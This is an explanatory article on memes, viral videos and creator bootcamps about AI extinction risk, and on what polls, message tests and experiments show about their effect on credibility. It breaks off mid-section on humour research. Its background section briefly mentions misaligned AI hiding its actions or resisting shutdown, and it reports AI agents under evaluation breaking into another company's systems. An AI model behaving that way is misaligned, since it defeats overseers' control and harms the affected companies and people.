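# Provocative and meme-style messaging about AI risk: its effect on public credibility, and what polling shows

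## What provocative messaging is, and how its effect on credibility can be measured

Provocative messaging about AI risk uses jokes, shock, exaggeration or bluntness to draw attention to the dangers of artificial intelligence. It includes memes (images, jokes or short videos that people share and adapt online), parody, sensational video titles and slogans about everyone dying. The people who make it usually want the public to notice AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control away from humanity. Some people who share that concern think the style leads the public to dismiss the warning.

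Researchers who take AI existential risk seriously broadly reason that developers cannot fully predict or control what an AI system learns in training, so a system can turn out misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users never intended. A capable enough misaligned system might hide its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing those goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists three conditions for such a loss of control: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio argued that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment were all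 present that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance. Yet most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One person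 can hold both views, since a 5% chance with no date attached is not an imminent danger.

### From elite institutions to the mass public

For about a decade, advocates spoke mainly to elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade influential institutions that the risk from AI was real, and that the people trained with this money found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government.

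The open letters of 2023 reached a much wider audience but still relied on the standing of their signatories for their influence. In March the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

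Advocates interpret the results differently. Wilson argues in *Effective AI Outreach*, a case for building a mass movement, that the pause letter won no immediate pause but widened the range of policies that politicians would discuss. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found from internet searches that public interest in "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low throughout. These claims are compatible, because a letter can influence politicians while the public hardly notices it.

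By 2025 several organisations were paying for popular media. The Future of Life Institute started a digital media accelerator that year and has funded 30 projects through it. In February 2026 it was also running an advertising campaign that the organisers described to The National (2026) as "pro-human". ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors videos by established YouTube creators. A fellowship in Berkeley, California, gave experienced creators eight weeks of support and required 60% of their output to deal with AI's effects on society. At its closing event Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI-safety nonprofit Palisade Research, said the strategy had changed because the field now had plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but lacked people who could explain it to everyone else.

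In July 2026, nearly 60 creators lived rent-free in a Berkeley conference centre for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, where they had to post a short video every day or leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most established organisations concerned with AI existential risk, paid part of the cost. The organisers told participants that they didn't have to mention AI at all, according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. The organisers hoped to help creators build audiences that trusted them, and to have friends with large followings to call on if needed.

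### Four kinds of provocation

People who argue about "memes" often mean different things. Some mean jokes about the danger or the people who worry about it. For example, the AI Risk Network, a podcast producer, promotes a show called *Last Laugh* with the description "Comedians breaking through denial". The risk is that the audience enjoys the joke and concludes that the speaker is not serious.

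Parody imitates a familiar form and exaggerates it until the target looks absurd or sinister. An example would be a billboard for an invented AI company that cheerfully promises to make people obsolete. Parody depends on the audience recognising the imitation, and someone driving past the billboard may think the company is real.

Sensational packaging refers to the title and image used to present a piece of content, which may itself be sober. ControlAI has backed videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Such a title is clickbait only if it exaggerates what the video contains, so you have to watch the video to judge.

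A blunt claim doesn't have to contain a joke or an exaggeration. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because that is their thesis. Readers may find the title shocking or wrong, but toning it down would change the claim, whereas retitling a video doesn't change its argument. Real messages mix these types, as in "Plz Don't Kill Us", which makes a blunt claim with jokey spelling.

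### Four outcomes

Whether provocation works depends on which of four outcomes one measures. Attention is whether people click, watch, share or remember a message. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy the audience judges the person or group speaking to be. Issue seriousness is how real and important the audience judges the problem to be, whoever speaks about it. Action is what people do in response, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative, giving money or changing their vote.

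Suppose a viewer clicks on a video because the title promises a secret that AI companies are hiding, but the video contains only a competent explanation of published research. The video gains a view, but the viewer now trusts the channel less. The viewer may also worry a little more about AI because the explanation was good, but does nothing about it. Researchers who measured only one of these outcomes could conclude that the video succeeded, failed or had no effect, depending on which one they measured.

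In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", in a thread that drew more than 170 million views. The news publication Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm linked to AI-safety figures had been working with him on media appearances, although he had answered "Not at all" when a television host asked about help from third parties. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* pointed out that the Pirate Wires report did not challenge his claims about AI. A reader could therefore come to doubt Coxon while remaining just as worried about AI. How many readers did so is unknown, because the view count measures attention rather than trust.

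### Two rival hypotheses

One argument for provocative messaging is that it reaches people whom sober writing never reaches, since most of the public does not read policy papers. *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* argues that most outreach went to viewers of long YouTube videos and missed younger people, and reports that the clips reached more than a million people in two weeks. A participant at Plz Don't Kill Us told Transformer that people are hungry to hear about AI but that those who understand it are not "goofy and engaging". Bluntness may also help in conversation. Ladish found that strangers in bars and airports asked to hear more when he told them "I think we might all die", while the technical vocabulary of his field meant nothing to them. Wilson argues from history that governments moved on nuclear weapons after mass movements and popular culture, including the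 satirical film *Dr. Strangelove*, had made the danger vivid.

The dismissal hypothesis is that provocative messaging teaches people to dismiss the issue. People who first encounter AI existential risk through a joke or a lurid thumbnail may dismiss it as internet nonsense and stop listening before they hear a careful argument. Provocation can also lead to judgement by association, in which people think less of a whole cause because of its weakest or most extreme advocates. Scientists who have never made a meme would then lose credibility because of other people's memes.

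Trippenbach and colleagues give a psychological version of this view, based on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death defend themselves by minimising or rejecting the information. They expect a title as stark as Yudkowsky and Soares's to catch the public's attention and then be actively dismissed. They also think killer-robot films have inclined audiences to group AI takeover with superhero villains. They base the step from attention to dismissal on research about mortality in other settings, such as advertising and cancer care. Their argument applies to any talk of extinction, including the one-sentence statement of 2023, so it is an objection to raising the subject at least as much as to a provocative tone.

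Both hypotheses can hold, for different people, so reach alone cannot show whether a message helps. If *N* people see a message, and as a result a share *p* of them take the issue more seriously and a share *q* take it less seriously, the net change is *N*(*p* − *q*). A video with a million viewers that moves 3% of them towards concern and 1% away from it produces a net gain of 20,000 people. If those percentages were swapped, the result would be a net loss of 20,000, and a larger audience would increase the loss. The formula also counts every viewer equally, but an advocate who needs the trust of a few dozen legislators may care more about them than about the million viewers.

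### What each kind of evidence can show

View counts measure only attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. These counts do not show what viewers believed afterwards, and comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a sensational title, because an established creator already has an audience.

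A single poll records people's answers to one wording on one occasion. It can show that many people worry about AI without showing the issue's salience, meaning where people rank it among other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues report that polls in several countries have found around 60% of people concerned about losing control of AI, yet people rank AI low among other problems. A single poll also can't show whether a message caused an opinion. If people who have seen a meme are more worried than people who have not, the meme may have worried them, or worried people may follow accounts that post memes.

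Repeated polls also show when opinion changes. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites the pollster David Shor's finding that, around the time of Coxon's resignation, AI's salience rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. A national trend can't show how much of the rise came from the viral thread, because the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, congressional interest and heavy news coverage all fell in the same period.

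Message tests show people several messages and measure which they prefer or which changes their views. One common design forces people to choose between messages. Trippenbach and colleagues used a version called maximum difference scaling, in which each of 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. There were 18 messages and 15 rounds, so each person saw each message about three times. Forced choices distinguish between messages that people would all rate "quite good" on an ordinary scale. But the scores are relative, because people must pick a most and a least compelling message even if all four leave them indifferent or all four alarm them. A low score therefore does not mean that a message repels anybody. People who find a message compelling also may not act on it.

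Before-and-after surveys measure change in the same people. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026, and matched the answers of 89 people. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them gave the same answer both times. There was no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Kestin and Soares also warn that people who have just heard a speaker argue that the risk is high may feel pressure to give a high estimate.

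The lack of a control group matters even more over days or weeks. Imagine a month-long meme campaign. Of 100 people who see it, 40 call AI existential risk serious at the start and 52 at the end, a rise of 12. During the same month, an AI accident fills the news, and among 100 similar people who never see the campaign, the number rises from 40 to 49. The accident and other background events therefore account for a rise of 9, which leaves 3 for the campaign. If the campaign's makers had surveyed only their own audience, they would have claimed a rise of 12 rather than 3. With groups this small, even the remaining 3 could easily be due to chance.

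The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A randomised experiment ensures this, apart from chance differences, by randomly assigning people to see a message or not. In a pilot study, Wilson randomly assigned 100 people to read one of four texts about AI risk. After about three minutes, 79% said that they had become more concerned, which he took as proof that short readings change minds. But everyone read one of the texts, so the random assignment could only compare the texts with each other, and the differences between them were small enough for chance to explain. The 79% also relies on people's own reports of how they had changed, on a scale with three grades of "more concerned" and one of "less". Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

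Even well-designed experiments usually show the message to people who have agreed to look at it. They can measure credibility and seriousness, but not whether the message would get a stranger to stop scrolling, which is what provocation is supposed to do well. Testing the effect of provocation also requires two versions that make the same claim in different tones. If one group sees a joke about extinction and the other reads a sober article about jobs, any difference between the groups may come from the topic rather than the tone.

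## The dispute among advocates over memes and short videos

### Kat Woods on Reddit

In early 2025, a user called just_browsing posted a complaint titled "Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods" on LessWrong, a forum about careful reasoning where many members worry about AI existential risk. Woods, who runs the AI-safety charity Nonlinear, was posting several times a day to Reddit forums about AI, including r/singularity, r/OpenAI and r/Futurology, and often put the same item in several of them. She seemed to have made some of the memes herself, but most of what she posted came from other people: screenshots of tweets, jokes about philosophy or productivity, and articles and videos with catchy titles.

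Much of the complaint was about taste and manners. The critic found the jokes unfunny and about fifteen years out of date, missed the days when each forum had its own character, and objected that Woods had re-uploaded a small creator's video instead of linking to it. One objection concerned credibility. just_browsing agreed with Woods that AI safety is a pressing issue but disliked the "packaging", saying that one meme gave the impression that every objection to AI existential risk is easy to debunk and that only a stupid person would raise one, whereas thoughtful people who have spent years on the question find it hard and uncertain. In a later reply, the critic suggested that "sufficiently bad memes" might cause people not to take AI safety seriously, which is the simplest form of the dismissal hypothesis.

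The best evidence Woods's defenders had was karma, the score a Reddit post gets from users' votes. One reader spent about five minutes going through her posts and found that most scored at least as well as the average post in the same forum. A few were very popular, and the comments were often sceptical but rarely derisive. Another reader noticed that r/singularity, once very optimistic, had grown much more concerned about safety within six months.

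just_browsing replied that high karma is also what one would see if the people who disliked the memes had left. Suppose 1,000 people read a forum, and 600 of them like the memes while 400 do not. If 300 of the 400 stop reading, approval among those who remain rises from 60% to 86%, although nobody has changed their mind. The drift of r/singularity is no easier to interpret, because AI itself advanced during those months and people joined the forum as well as leaving it. Karma does count against the strongest version of the complaint, that the memes repelled nearly everyone who saw them. It leaves open what the people who scrolled past thought.

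In several replies, commenters said that the critic was applying LessWrong's norms to other sites. Writers on LessWrong are expected to explain rather than persuade, a norm that few other places on the internet share. On Reddit, a meme appears among other memes, and nobody expects an essay. This answers the charge that the posts were shallow, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that one of them misrepresented how settled the question is, since a joke can mislead people anywhere.

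Other readers accused the critic of presenting personal taste as strategy. A campaigner who had worked in both animal activism and AI safety wrote that insiders were embarrassed to be associated with Woods and were disguising this as concern for the cause. She argued that someone who wanted to know whether the memes worked could have run an internet survey or asked Woods privately. Another reader pointed out that the post did ask whether the memes were changing minds. Its only answer, however, was the author's own reaction, and the author admitted to not being the intended audience. People who already accept the argument and have read hundreds of jokes about it are badly placed to judge how a newcomer will react to the first one, and that includes the insiders who said they found the memes funny.

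### The comparison with PETA

just_browsing compared Woods's memes to the publicity of PETA, the animal-rights group known for stunts and shocking advertisements. The critic had become vegan after reading essays by Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, and watching footage of machines grinding up male chicks. PETA's material had played no part. The critic thought that PETA had perhaps got some vegetarian dishes onto fast-food menus while souring the public on vegetarians.

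One reader answered with a list of victories from PETA's own website. McDonald's agreed to basic welfare improvements in 1995, after two years of negotiations and more than 400 demonstrations, and the Ringling Bros. circus stopped using animals after 36 years of protests. Even if PETA deserves all the credit it claims, these campaigns worked by putting pressure on particular companies. A company can give in to stop the demonstrations without anyone changing their opinion of animals. A meme about AI puts no such pressure on anyone, so the list is weak evidence about whether memes persuade people.

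The campaigner argued more persuasively that people get angry at PETA because they feel accused, yet still revise their view of how it is acceptable to treat animals. More moderate groups such as the Humane Society then get the credit, she wrote. In her view, a group can lose credibility while people take its issue more seriously, and being disliked is part of the job. She was describing a radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals change support for its moderates. Her evidence was her own experience rather than data, and she thought PETA was a poor comparison for Woods, whose memes are much milder.

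The effect she described depends on the audience knowing that the moderates exist. People who resent PETA can turn to the Humane Society, which has been familiar for decades, but someone who first hears of AI existential risk from a meme on r/singularity may know of no other advocate to turn to.

Years before the quarrel over Woods, just_browsing wrote a note about the incentives to make controversial statements, drawing on an interview with the pollster David Shor about the Democratic Party. An activist who says something controversial gets attention, a career and perhaps funding, while everyone on the same side shares the damage. The note suggested that this should hurt most where a movement depends on a few all-or-nothing contests, such as elections, and less where many people act separately. Veganism, for example, can grow through individual decisions about what to eat. Advocates who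 want a law or an international treaty on AI are closer to the electoral case, because they need a majority at a particular moment.

The X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes takes its name from a jokey term for work meant to stop AI from killing everyone. People see its posts mainly because they follow the account or a friend shares them. Victor Li and other contributors compiled a large collection of memes, mostly from that account, into the AI Safety Memes Wiki, which the educational site AI Safety Info adopted alongside its index of videos. The reasoning was that a good meme makes a key point easy to remember and pass on. Such a library mostly serves people who are already interested, so it carries little of the risk that worried Woods's critic but also does little to reach strangers.

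### Plz Don't Kill Us

Plz Don't Kill Us, a July 2026 bootcamp that MIRI helped pay for, was meant to reach strangers. Aella, a writer, sex worker and amateur data scientist, founded it with Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven, the conference centre that hosted it. Aella had watched technical people try to explain AI risk and thought they were terrible at it.

Each day, the fellows had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 pm. Transformer reported that the videos could be about anything, provided they were not "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. Mentors included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the video essayist CJ the X and, by video call, the musician Grimes. Fellows received $2,000, according to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow*.

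The organisers made the programme off-putting on purpose. Its website used rainbow-coloured Comic Sans and floating sparkles, and the application form contained a compulsory question about whether, if forced to have sex with a cow, the applicant would prefer it dead or alive. An organiser who goes by keltan told Transformer that the question let people who would be shocked by the other participants rule themselves out before they arrived. Fernandez said it made clear that the programme had no public relations or human resources department. He has also argued that such provocations ensure that the AI company Anthropic will never fund the organisers and signal that they are not for sale. Some people worried about existential risk from AI begged the organisers to remove the question, but they refused.

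The question about bestiality could have filtered applicants without the public seeing it, but it became the best-known fact about the programme. After Grimes promoted the bootcamp on TikTok, Gazetteer SF found commenters asking what the catch was, and some calling it a cult or a sex-trafficking scheme. The reporter attributed some of this to trolls who dislike a woman writing openly about sex. Still, the question signals independence only to people who know what the organisers want to be independent of. To viewers who came from Grimes's video without that context, the question, combined with free housing and a stipend, looked like a reason to stay away.

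Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, made a TikTok correcting misinformation about how much water data centres use. It got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes, while an influential Substack essay by Andy Masley on the same subject got 452 likes. Likes on the two sites are not equivalent, since TikTok shows videos to people who never asked for them, while Substack readers have usually chosen the writer. The bootcamp also can't be given all the credit, because NessAiver was skilled enough before July to have been a mentor. And his video defended AI against a popular complaint rather than warning about its risks, though it may have earned him trust that he could later use to talk about extinction.

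The most-watched video in the programme's feed had nothing to do with AI. It showed a woman running into her best friend's arms until she admits she texted her ex-boyfriend. Another success was a fellow's attempt to make salt from his tears. Most fellows never went viral. The organisers were happier about people like Avalon Warren, who has more than 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about hair, make-up and fashion. By the end of the month she had made a video about the break-in at Hugging Face. This was close to the organisers' idea of success, which was for a creator to change her own mind and bring the subject to an audience that already likes her. keltan also hoped that the programme would prove to have bought more views per dollar than advertising, though that measures only attention.

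Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos about AI and never saw one that argued against taking existential risk seriously, although Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make that argument. At a protest in San Francisco that July, she also recognised posters that fellows had made, including one that read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE".

Becca, an opera singer among the fellows, had been to the same protest. She said that friends with no interest in AI feel an "automatic ick" when the subject comes up, and that she had felt it strongly herself at the march. "This makes us very dunkable", she said, meaning easy to mock online. This is one person's impression, but she was the kind of outsider the programme wanted, and it hoped to reach the friends she described.

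CJ the X instead said the dislike arose because the people warning about AI live among the people who build it, talk like them and use AI more than anyone. If that is right, the public judges the warning by its association with Silicon Valley, and a sillier presentation won't change that. CJ advised the organisers to let people with other grievances about AI lead, but doubted that the organisers were "willing to let go of being right". A campaign led by people who care mainly about jobs or family life may win more support, but it may press for policies that do little about extinction.

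### The charge of astroturfing

Astroturfing means paying for a campaign and making it look like a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. When applications opened, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm had just run an eight-week bootcamp for content creators, wrote on X that the inner circle of AI doomerism was "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money".

Transformer put the charge to fellows and organisers, and most were unconcerned. Camden, a fellow, agreed that the programme fitted the technical definition. Wyn, another fellow, replied that artists have always needed funding and succeed only if audiences connect with them. The organisers defended the programme by saying they had picked people with varied politics and left them free to ignore AI.

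Wyn is right that money alone doesn't make a message false or a following fake. But it matters to viewers whether the creator would have said the same thing unpaid, and whether they can find out who paid. The freedom to post about anything helps with the first but makes the second harder, because the organisers also hoped to have friendly creators to call on in future. A follower who comes for the jokes in 2026 and hears a warning about AI in 2028 is unlikely to connect the warning with the creator's month in Berkeley. As in Jacob Coxon's case, discovering the connection could damage trust in the creator without weakening the argument about AI.

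### The Frame Fellowship

The Frame Fellowship, whose closing event Jeffrey Ladish addressed, tried something similar in a more restrained style. Its website uses plain white type on black. Fellows had less freedom than creators at Plz Don't Kill Us because most of their work had to be about AI.

*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by Austin Chen's co-founder at Frame, describes Frame's first cohort. Between January and March 2026, 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants made over 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated 7 million views. Many fellows at least doubled their audiences, and 60% of the cohort later received funding, contracts or partnerships. Three universities contacted one fellow because of her videos about AI psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots.

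The cohort's 260 pieces drew seven million views, an average of about 27,000 each. A single TikTok by NessAiver drew nearly as many views as the whole cohort, which supports making many cheap videos in the hope that one becomes a huge hit. But viral jokes rarely lead to contracts and university contacts like Frame's, which are signs of credibility among professionals. The co-founder's first lesson from the cohort was to optimise for inputs, such as more videos and faster feedback, on the theory that good outcomes will follow. Those inputs don't measure whether viewers believed a video.

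Frame put more emphasis on expertise when choosing its second cohort. *Meet the Fellows* introduces 14 people who were to spend ten weeks in San Francisco from September 2026, in a programme meant to produce "credible communicators". They include a former CNBC correspondent, a professor who teaches AI ethics, an investigative journalist and a man with a doctorate in AI. Several were to work with an AI-safety organisation on reaching a wider public.

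Frame was accused of astroturfing despite its polished style. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report on its closing event begins "On an AstroTurf lawn", which accurately describes Lighthaven's grounds but also hints at the accusation. Critics who object to the funding will object whatever the style. An advocate choosing between the two styles can therefore mostly set this accusation aside and compare how each style affects people who have no opinion about the funders.

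### Fernandez's argument against himself

Fernandez set out the case against his own project before it began, in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* (Fernandez, 2026). He calls himself a promoter of moral panic because people who spread false panics in the past were also sure they were right, though he does not imply that this panic is mistaken. He thinks that moral panics and youth movements with lofty ambitions have bad records, and that people in his position therefore owe the public unusual honesty.

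Fernandez also argues that a campaign can lose ground by adding many weaker arguments to a few good ones, because this lowers their average quality. People who start out sceptical tend to judge a claim by the average reasonableness of the arguments they have met, rather than by the best argument that exists. He regards this as rational, because everybody wants recruits for some cause and nobody has time to find the best case for each.

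He accepted the reasoning and went ahead anyway. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, he spent eight hours deciding whether to abandon the bootcamp. One consideration was a rule of thumb that a simple argument should beat an ingenious one unless the ingenious one is airtight. He classed the point about average quality as ingenious, while his simple argument was that private companies are gambling with everyone's lives and that it is better for more people to know.

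That classification is doubtful. "People will judge us by the silliest thing they see" is a simple thought, and most people who have belonged to a political party or a church have had it. Both arguments are simple, so a rule that favours simple arguments gives no reason to prefer either one.

Fernandez writes that treating the matter as a trade-off finally convinced him. He plots each possible video on a graph by its epistemic virtue and its reach. Epistemic virtue is roughly how accurate the video is and how well it leaves people reasoning. He defines reach as how much its viewers now add to the political will to do something about AI companies. Some videos do badly on both, but the best available ones form a frontier, along which a creator can gain reach only by giving up some virtue. Hardly anyone would choose either end, a flawless paper with no readers or a lie that everybody believes.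 So a critic who wants more rigour has to say which point on the frontier would be better and why.

This is a fair demand, and it improves on the quarrel over Woods, in which each side mostly argued for a direction. But much depends on his definition of reach, which is based on a video's effect on political will. By that definition, a video that a million people watch and laugh off has little reach, and one that persuades them the whole subject is a joke has negative reach. The trade-off therefore makes provocative videos look worthwhile only if they persuade people, which was the question in dispute.

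Fernandez doesn't mind if an attractive presenter makes people more willing to watch an argument, but he objects if the presenter's looks make them more likely to believe it. By the same test, a silly costume that holds viewers' attention would be acceptable, but a frightening soundtrack that makes up for a missing step in the argument would not. In practice, the same feature often makes people both more willing to watch and more likely to believe.

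He has no tolerance at all for incitement to violence, and he won't accept deliberately misleading people, even for their own good. He would correct creators who make honest mistakes. If creators repeatedly fail to check things they could easily have checked, he would explain the problem several times and then publicly renounce them. He expects most of the risk to come from harder cases, where people mislead their audience about something complicated or their followers seem to reason worse over time in a way he can't pin down. He plans to judge these cases individually and lean towards inclusion.

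These limits protect the audience from being misled, but none of them would stop a truthful, harmless video from making the cause look ridiculous.

### Speaking as a professional

A staff member at the nonprofit ControlAI, a physicist who moved from technical AI-safety research to outreach, gives nearly the opposite advice. In early 2026 he told experts to stop sharing their opinions on everything else. He divides public figures into influencers, whom people follow for who they are and what they believe, and professionals, whom people listen to for what they know. Influencers depend on popularity, while professionals depend on credibility. He counts anyone who appears on the news to explain AI risk as a professional, even if they enjoy posting jokes.

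His example is an invented political scandal about alpine worms. An AI expert who attacks the worms loses the listeners who support them and ties AI risk to one political side. The expert also gives the AI industry a reason to tell pro-worm politicians not to listen, and changes no minds about worms, because nobody came to hear an AI expert's views on them. He recommends avoiding any argument that others couldn't repeat. He cites a real case, a public conversation between Senator Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. Hinton illustrated the power of persuasion by mentioning that talk alone can get people to invade the Capitol, and Sanders, who probably agreed with the politics, changed the subject.

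The advice is about partisan opinions and barely covers memes. It is also consistent with ControlAI's practice of paying for videos with lurid titles, since the author wants advocates to recruit existing influencers of many political persuasions. He and Fernandez could both approve of a fashion creator talking about the Hugging Face break-in, but they would disagree about an AI researcher doing so in face paint.

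Some who disagreed thought the advice was out of date. They argued that influencers now shape elections and policy, that trust in professionals has collapsed, and that decades of careful scientific messaging on climate and vaccines had ended in polarisation. Another reader doubted that experts can hide their politics by staying silent, because people are good at guessing them. This reader added that an expert who appears to hide their politics may lose more trust than one who states an unpopular view and gives reasons. The author's supporters blamed the collapse in trust on experts who had let their politics show, such as doctors who excused breaches of Covid rules when the gathering was for a cause they liked. That example fits both accounts, because the doctors strayed into politics and also said something about infection that was obviously inconsistent.

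Another suggestion was to let experts take sides, as long as there were some on each. The author replied that most people will have heard only one informed person talk about AI risk and won't know that another exists with the opposite politics, so they can't balance one against the other. The PETA comparison ran into the same difficulty.

One reader defended the professional style by pointing out that more than 100 British politicians have signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. Neither bootcamp has prompted comparable action from people whose support matters. But ControlAI also lobbied those politicians, so it is unclear from the signatures what its tone contributed.

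### Judgement by association, with numbers

One sceptic has described the effect that Fernandez feared. *Charlie G's Quick takes* had drawn attention to a TikTok critical of effective altruism that had almost 1 million views. The sceptic watched the video, agreed with it, and said that the best and worst arguments for AI safety seemed lumped together, which made it hard not to judge them all by the worst. The sceptic asked whether anyone would trust a community's views on pandemics if a tenth of its members constantly praised homeopathy. However, the sceptic's examples of bad arguments were *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast, and *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, both of which present themselves as serious analysis rather than memes.

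Invented numbers help explain why a serious report might do more damage than a joke. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the case for worrying about AI is sound. Most posts about anything are weak, so the reader expects 80% of posts to be weak if the case is sound and 95% if it is not. If we took one post from each of 1,000 causes that look the same to this reader, the 300 sound causes would yield 240 weak posts and the 700 unsound ones would yield 665. Seeing a weak post should therefore lower the reader's estimate that the case is sound from 30% to about 27% (240 out of 905).

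A single weak post therefore does little harm. Each further one multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.95, and after five the reader is down to about 15%. The result depends entirely on how much more often the reader expects to see such a post from an unsound cause than from a sound one:

| What the reader sees | How likely if the cause is sound | How likely if it is unsound | Reader's confidence afterwards |
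|---|---|---|---|
| One weak post | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| Five independent weak posts | 33% | 77% | 15% |
| One strong post | 20% | 5% | 63% |
| One weak meme, where memes are weak either way | 99% | 99% | 30% |
| One weak post from a professor | 20% | 60% | 13% |

If readers expect memes to be weak whatever cause they promote, they learn nothing from a weak one, and their confidence stays at 30%. To that extent, the reply that Reddit has its own norms is sound. A professor's weak post is more informative, because readers expect professors to have good arguments when good arguments exist. In the table, it lowers their confidence more than five weak posts from strangers do. ControlAI's advice to experts and Fernandez's recruitment of comedians can therefore both make sense, as long as the audience can tell the experts from the comedians.

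The five posts also have to be independent. Someone who recognises the same meme in five Reddit forums learns no more than from seeing it once. But someone who doesn't notice that one person posted all five may conclude that the whole movement talks like that. Woods's cross-posting was riskier in this respect than five different people posting one meme each, but only with inattentive readers.

Strong posts are rare in this example, so each one multiplies the reader's odds that the cause is sound by four, enough to cancel about eight weak ones. Suppose a sound cause has 80 weak posts and 20 strong ones in circulation, or four weak posts for every strong one. A reader who sees a fair sample of them will grow more confident over time. If a campaign adds 100 weak posts, there are nine weak posts for every strong one, and the same reader will slowly lose confidence even though the cause is just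 as sound. This is Fernandez's worry about average quality, and it doesn't apply if the extra 100 posts are memes that the reader doesn't treat as arguments.

Real readers may not add up every argument they see. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* includes the worry that if "crazy fringe protestors" are people's first exposure to the subject, later attempts to persuade them will be less effective. A reader who stops listening after one weak post will never see the strong one that would have made up for it. But a meme can also lead people to a strong argument they would never have looked for. With the numbers above, a viewer who sees a weak post and then a strong one ends at 59% confidence. If about 11 in every 100 viewers go on to the strong argument, average confidence returns to 30%, and if more do, it rises above 30%.

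## Jokes and satire: experiments, and a parody company's billboards

Nobody in the dispute over whether AI-safety memes are embarrassing cited an experiment. Science communication researchers have run several on what happens when scientists, doctors and public agencies joke about their subject. One of these experiments used a cartoon about AI, but none used jokes about extinction.

### A scientist's cartoon about self-driving cars

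*Wit meets wisdom* (Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from October 2020 in which 2,212 American adults each saw one screenshot of a Twitter conversation. In the conversation, an invented scientist, "Dr. Jamie Devon", shared a post containing a cartoon of two self-driving cars, and two invented users replied.

Each person saw one of four versions, assigned at random. The version without humour showed the cars and some facts about the technology. The satirical version had a caption about two cars adjusting smoothly to each other, with no problem "unless the slab of meat inside interferes with its A.I. mode", as quoted in the University of Georgia's *Using humor in communication helps scientists connect, build trust*. In the third version, the cars presented the facts as if they were people, and in the fourth they told the joke.

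Participants then rated amusement, likability and legitimacy on seven-point scales. For amusement, they rated how funny and humorous they found the conversation. For likability, they rated how warm, likable, friendly and approachable Devon, the scientist, seemed. For legitimacy, they rated whether the conversation was an appropriate and legitimate source of science information. Likability and legitimacy both bear on source credibility, but neither rating directly measures Devon's perceived honesty or knowledge of the subject.

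The jokes amused people, but only modestly. The humourless version scored about 4.3 for amusement. Satire raised the score by 0.32 points, humanised cars raised it by the same amount, and the two together raised it by 0.53. The version people saw explained only about 1% of the variation in amusement. People who were more amused also gave better ratings. Each extra point of amusement was associated with 0.48 points more likability and 0.46 points more legitimacy.

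The University of Georgia, where Frank was a doctoral candidate, announced that audiences are more likely to find researchers trustworthy and credible when they use humour. That doesn't follow from the ratings, because the joke may have made people who didn't laugh rate Devon lower, even if people who laughed rated Devon highly.

### Helping the people who laugh, or helping on average

A joke can improve a scientist's ratings by amusing people, who then think better of the scientist. Statisticians call this the indirect effect. The direct effect is any other change the joke makes to the ratings, which could include lowering them by making the scientist seem frivolous. A scientist deciding whether to joke needs to know the total effect, which is the sum of the two.

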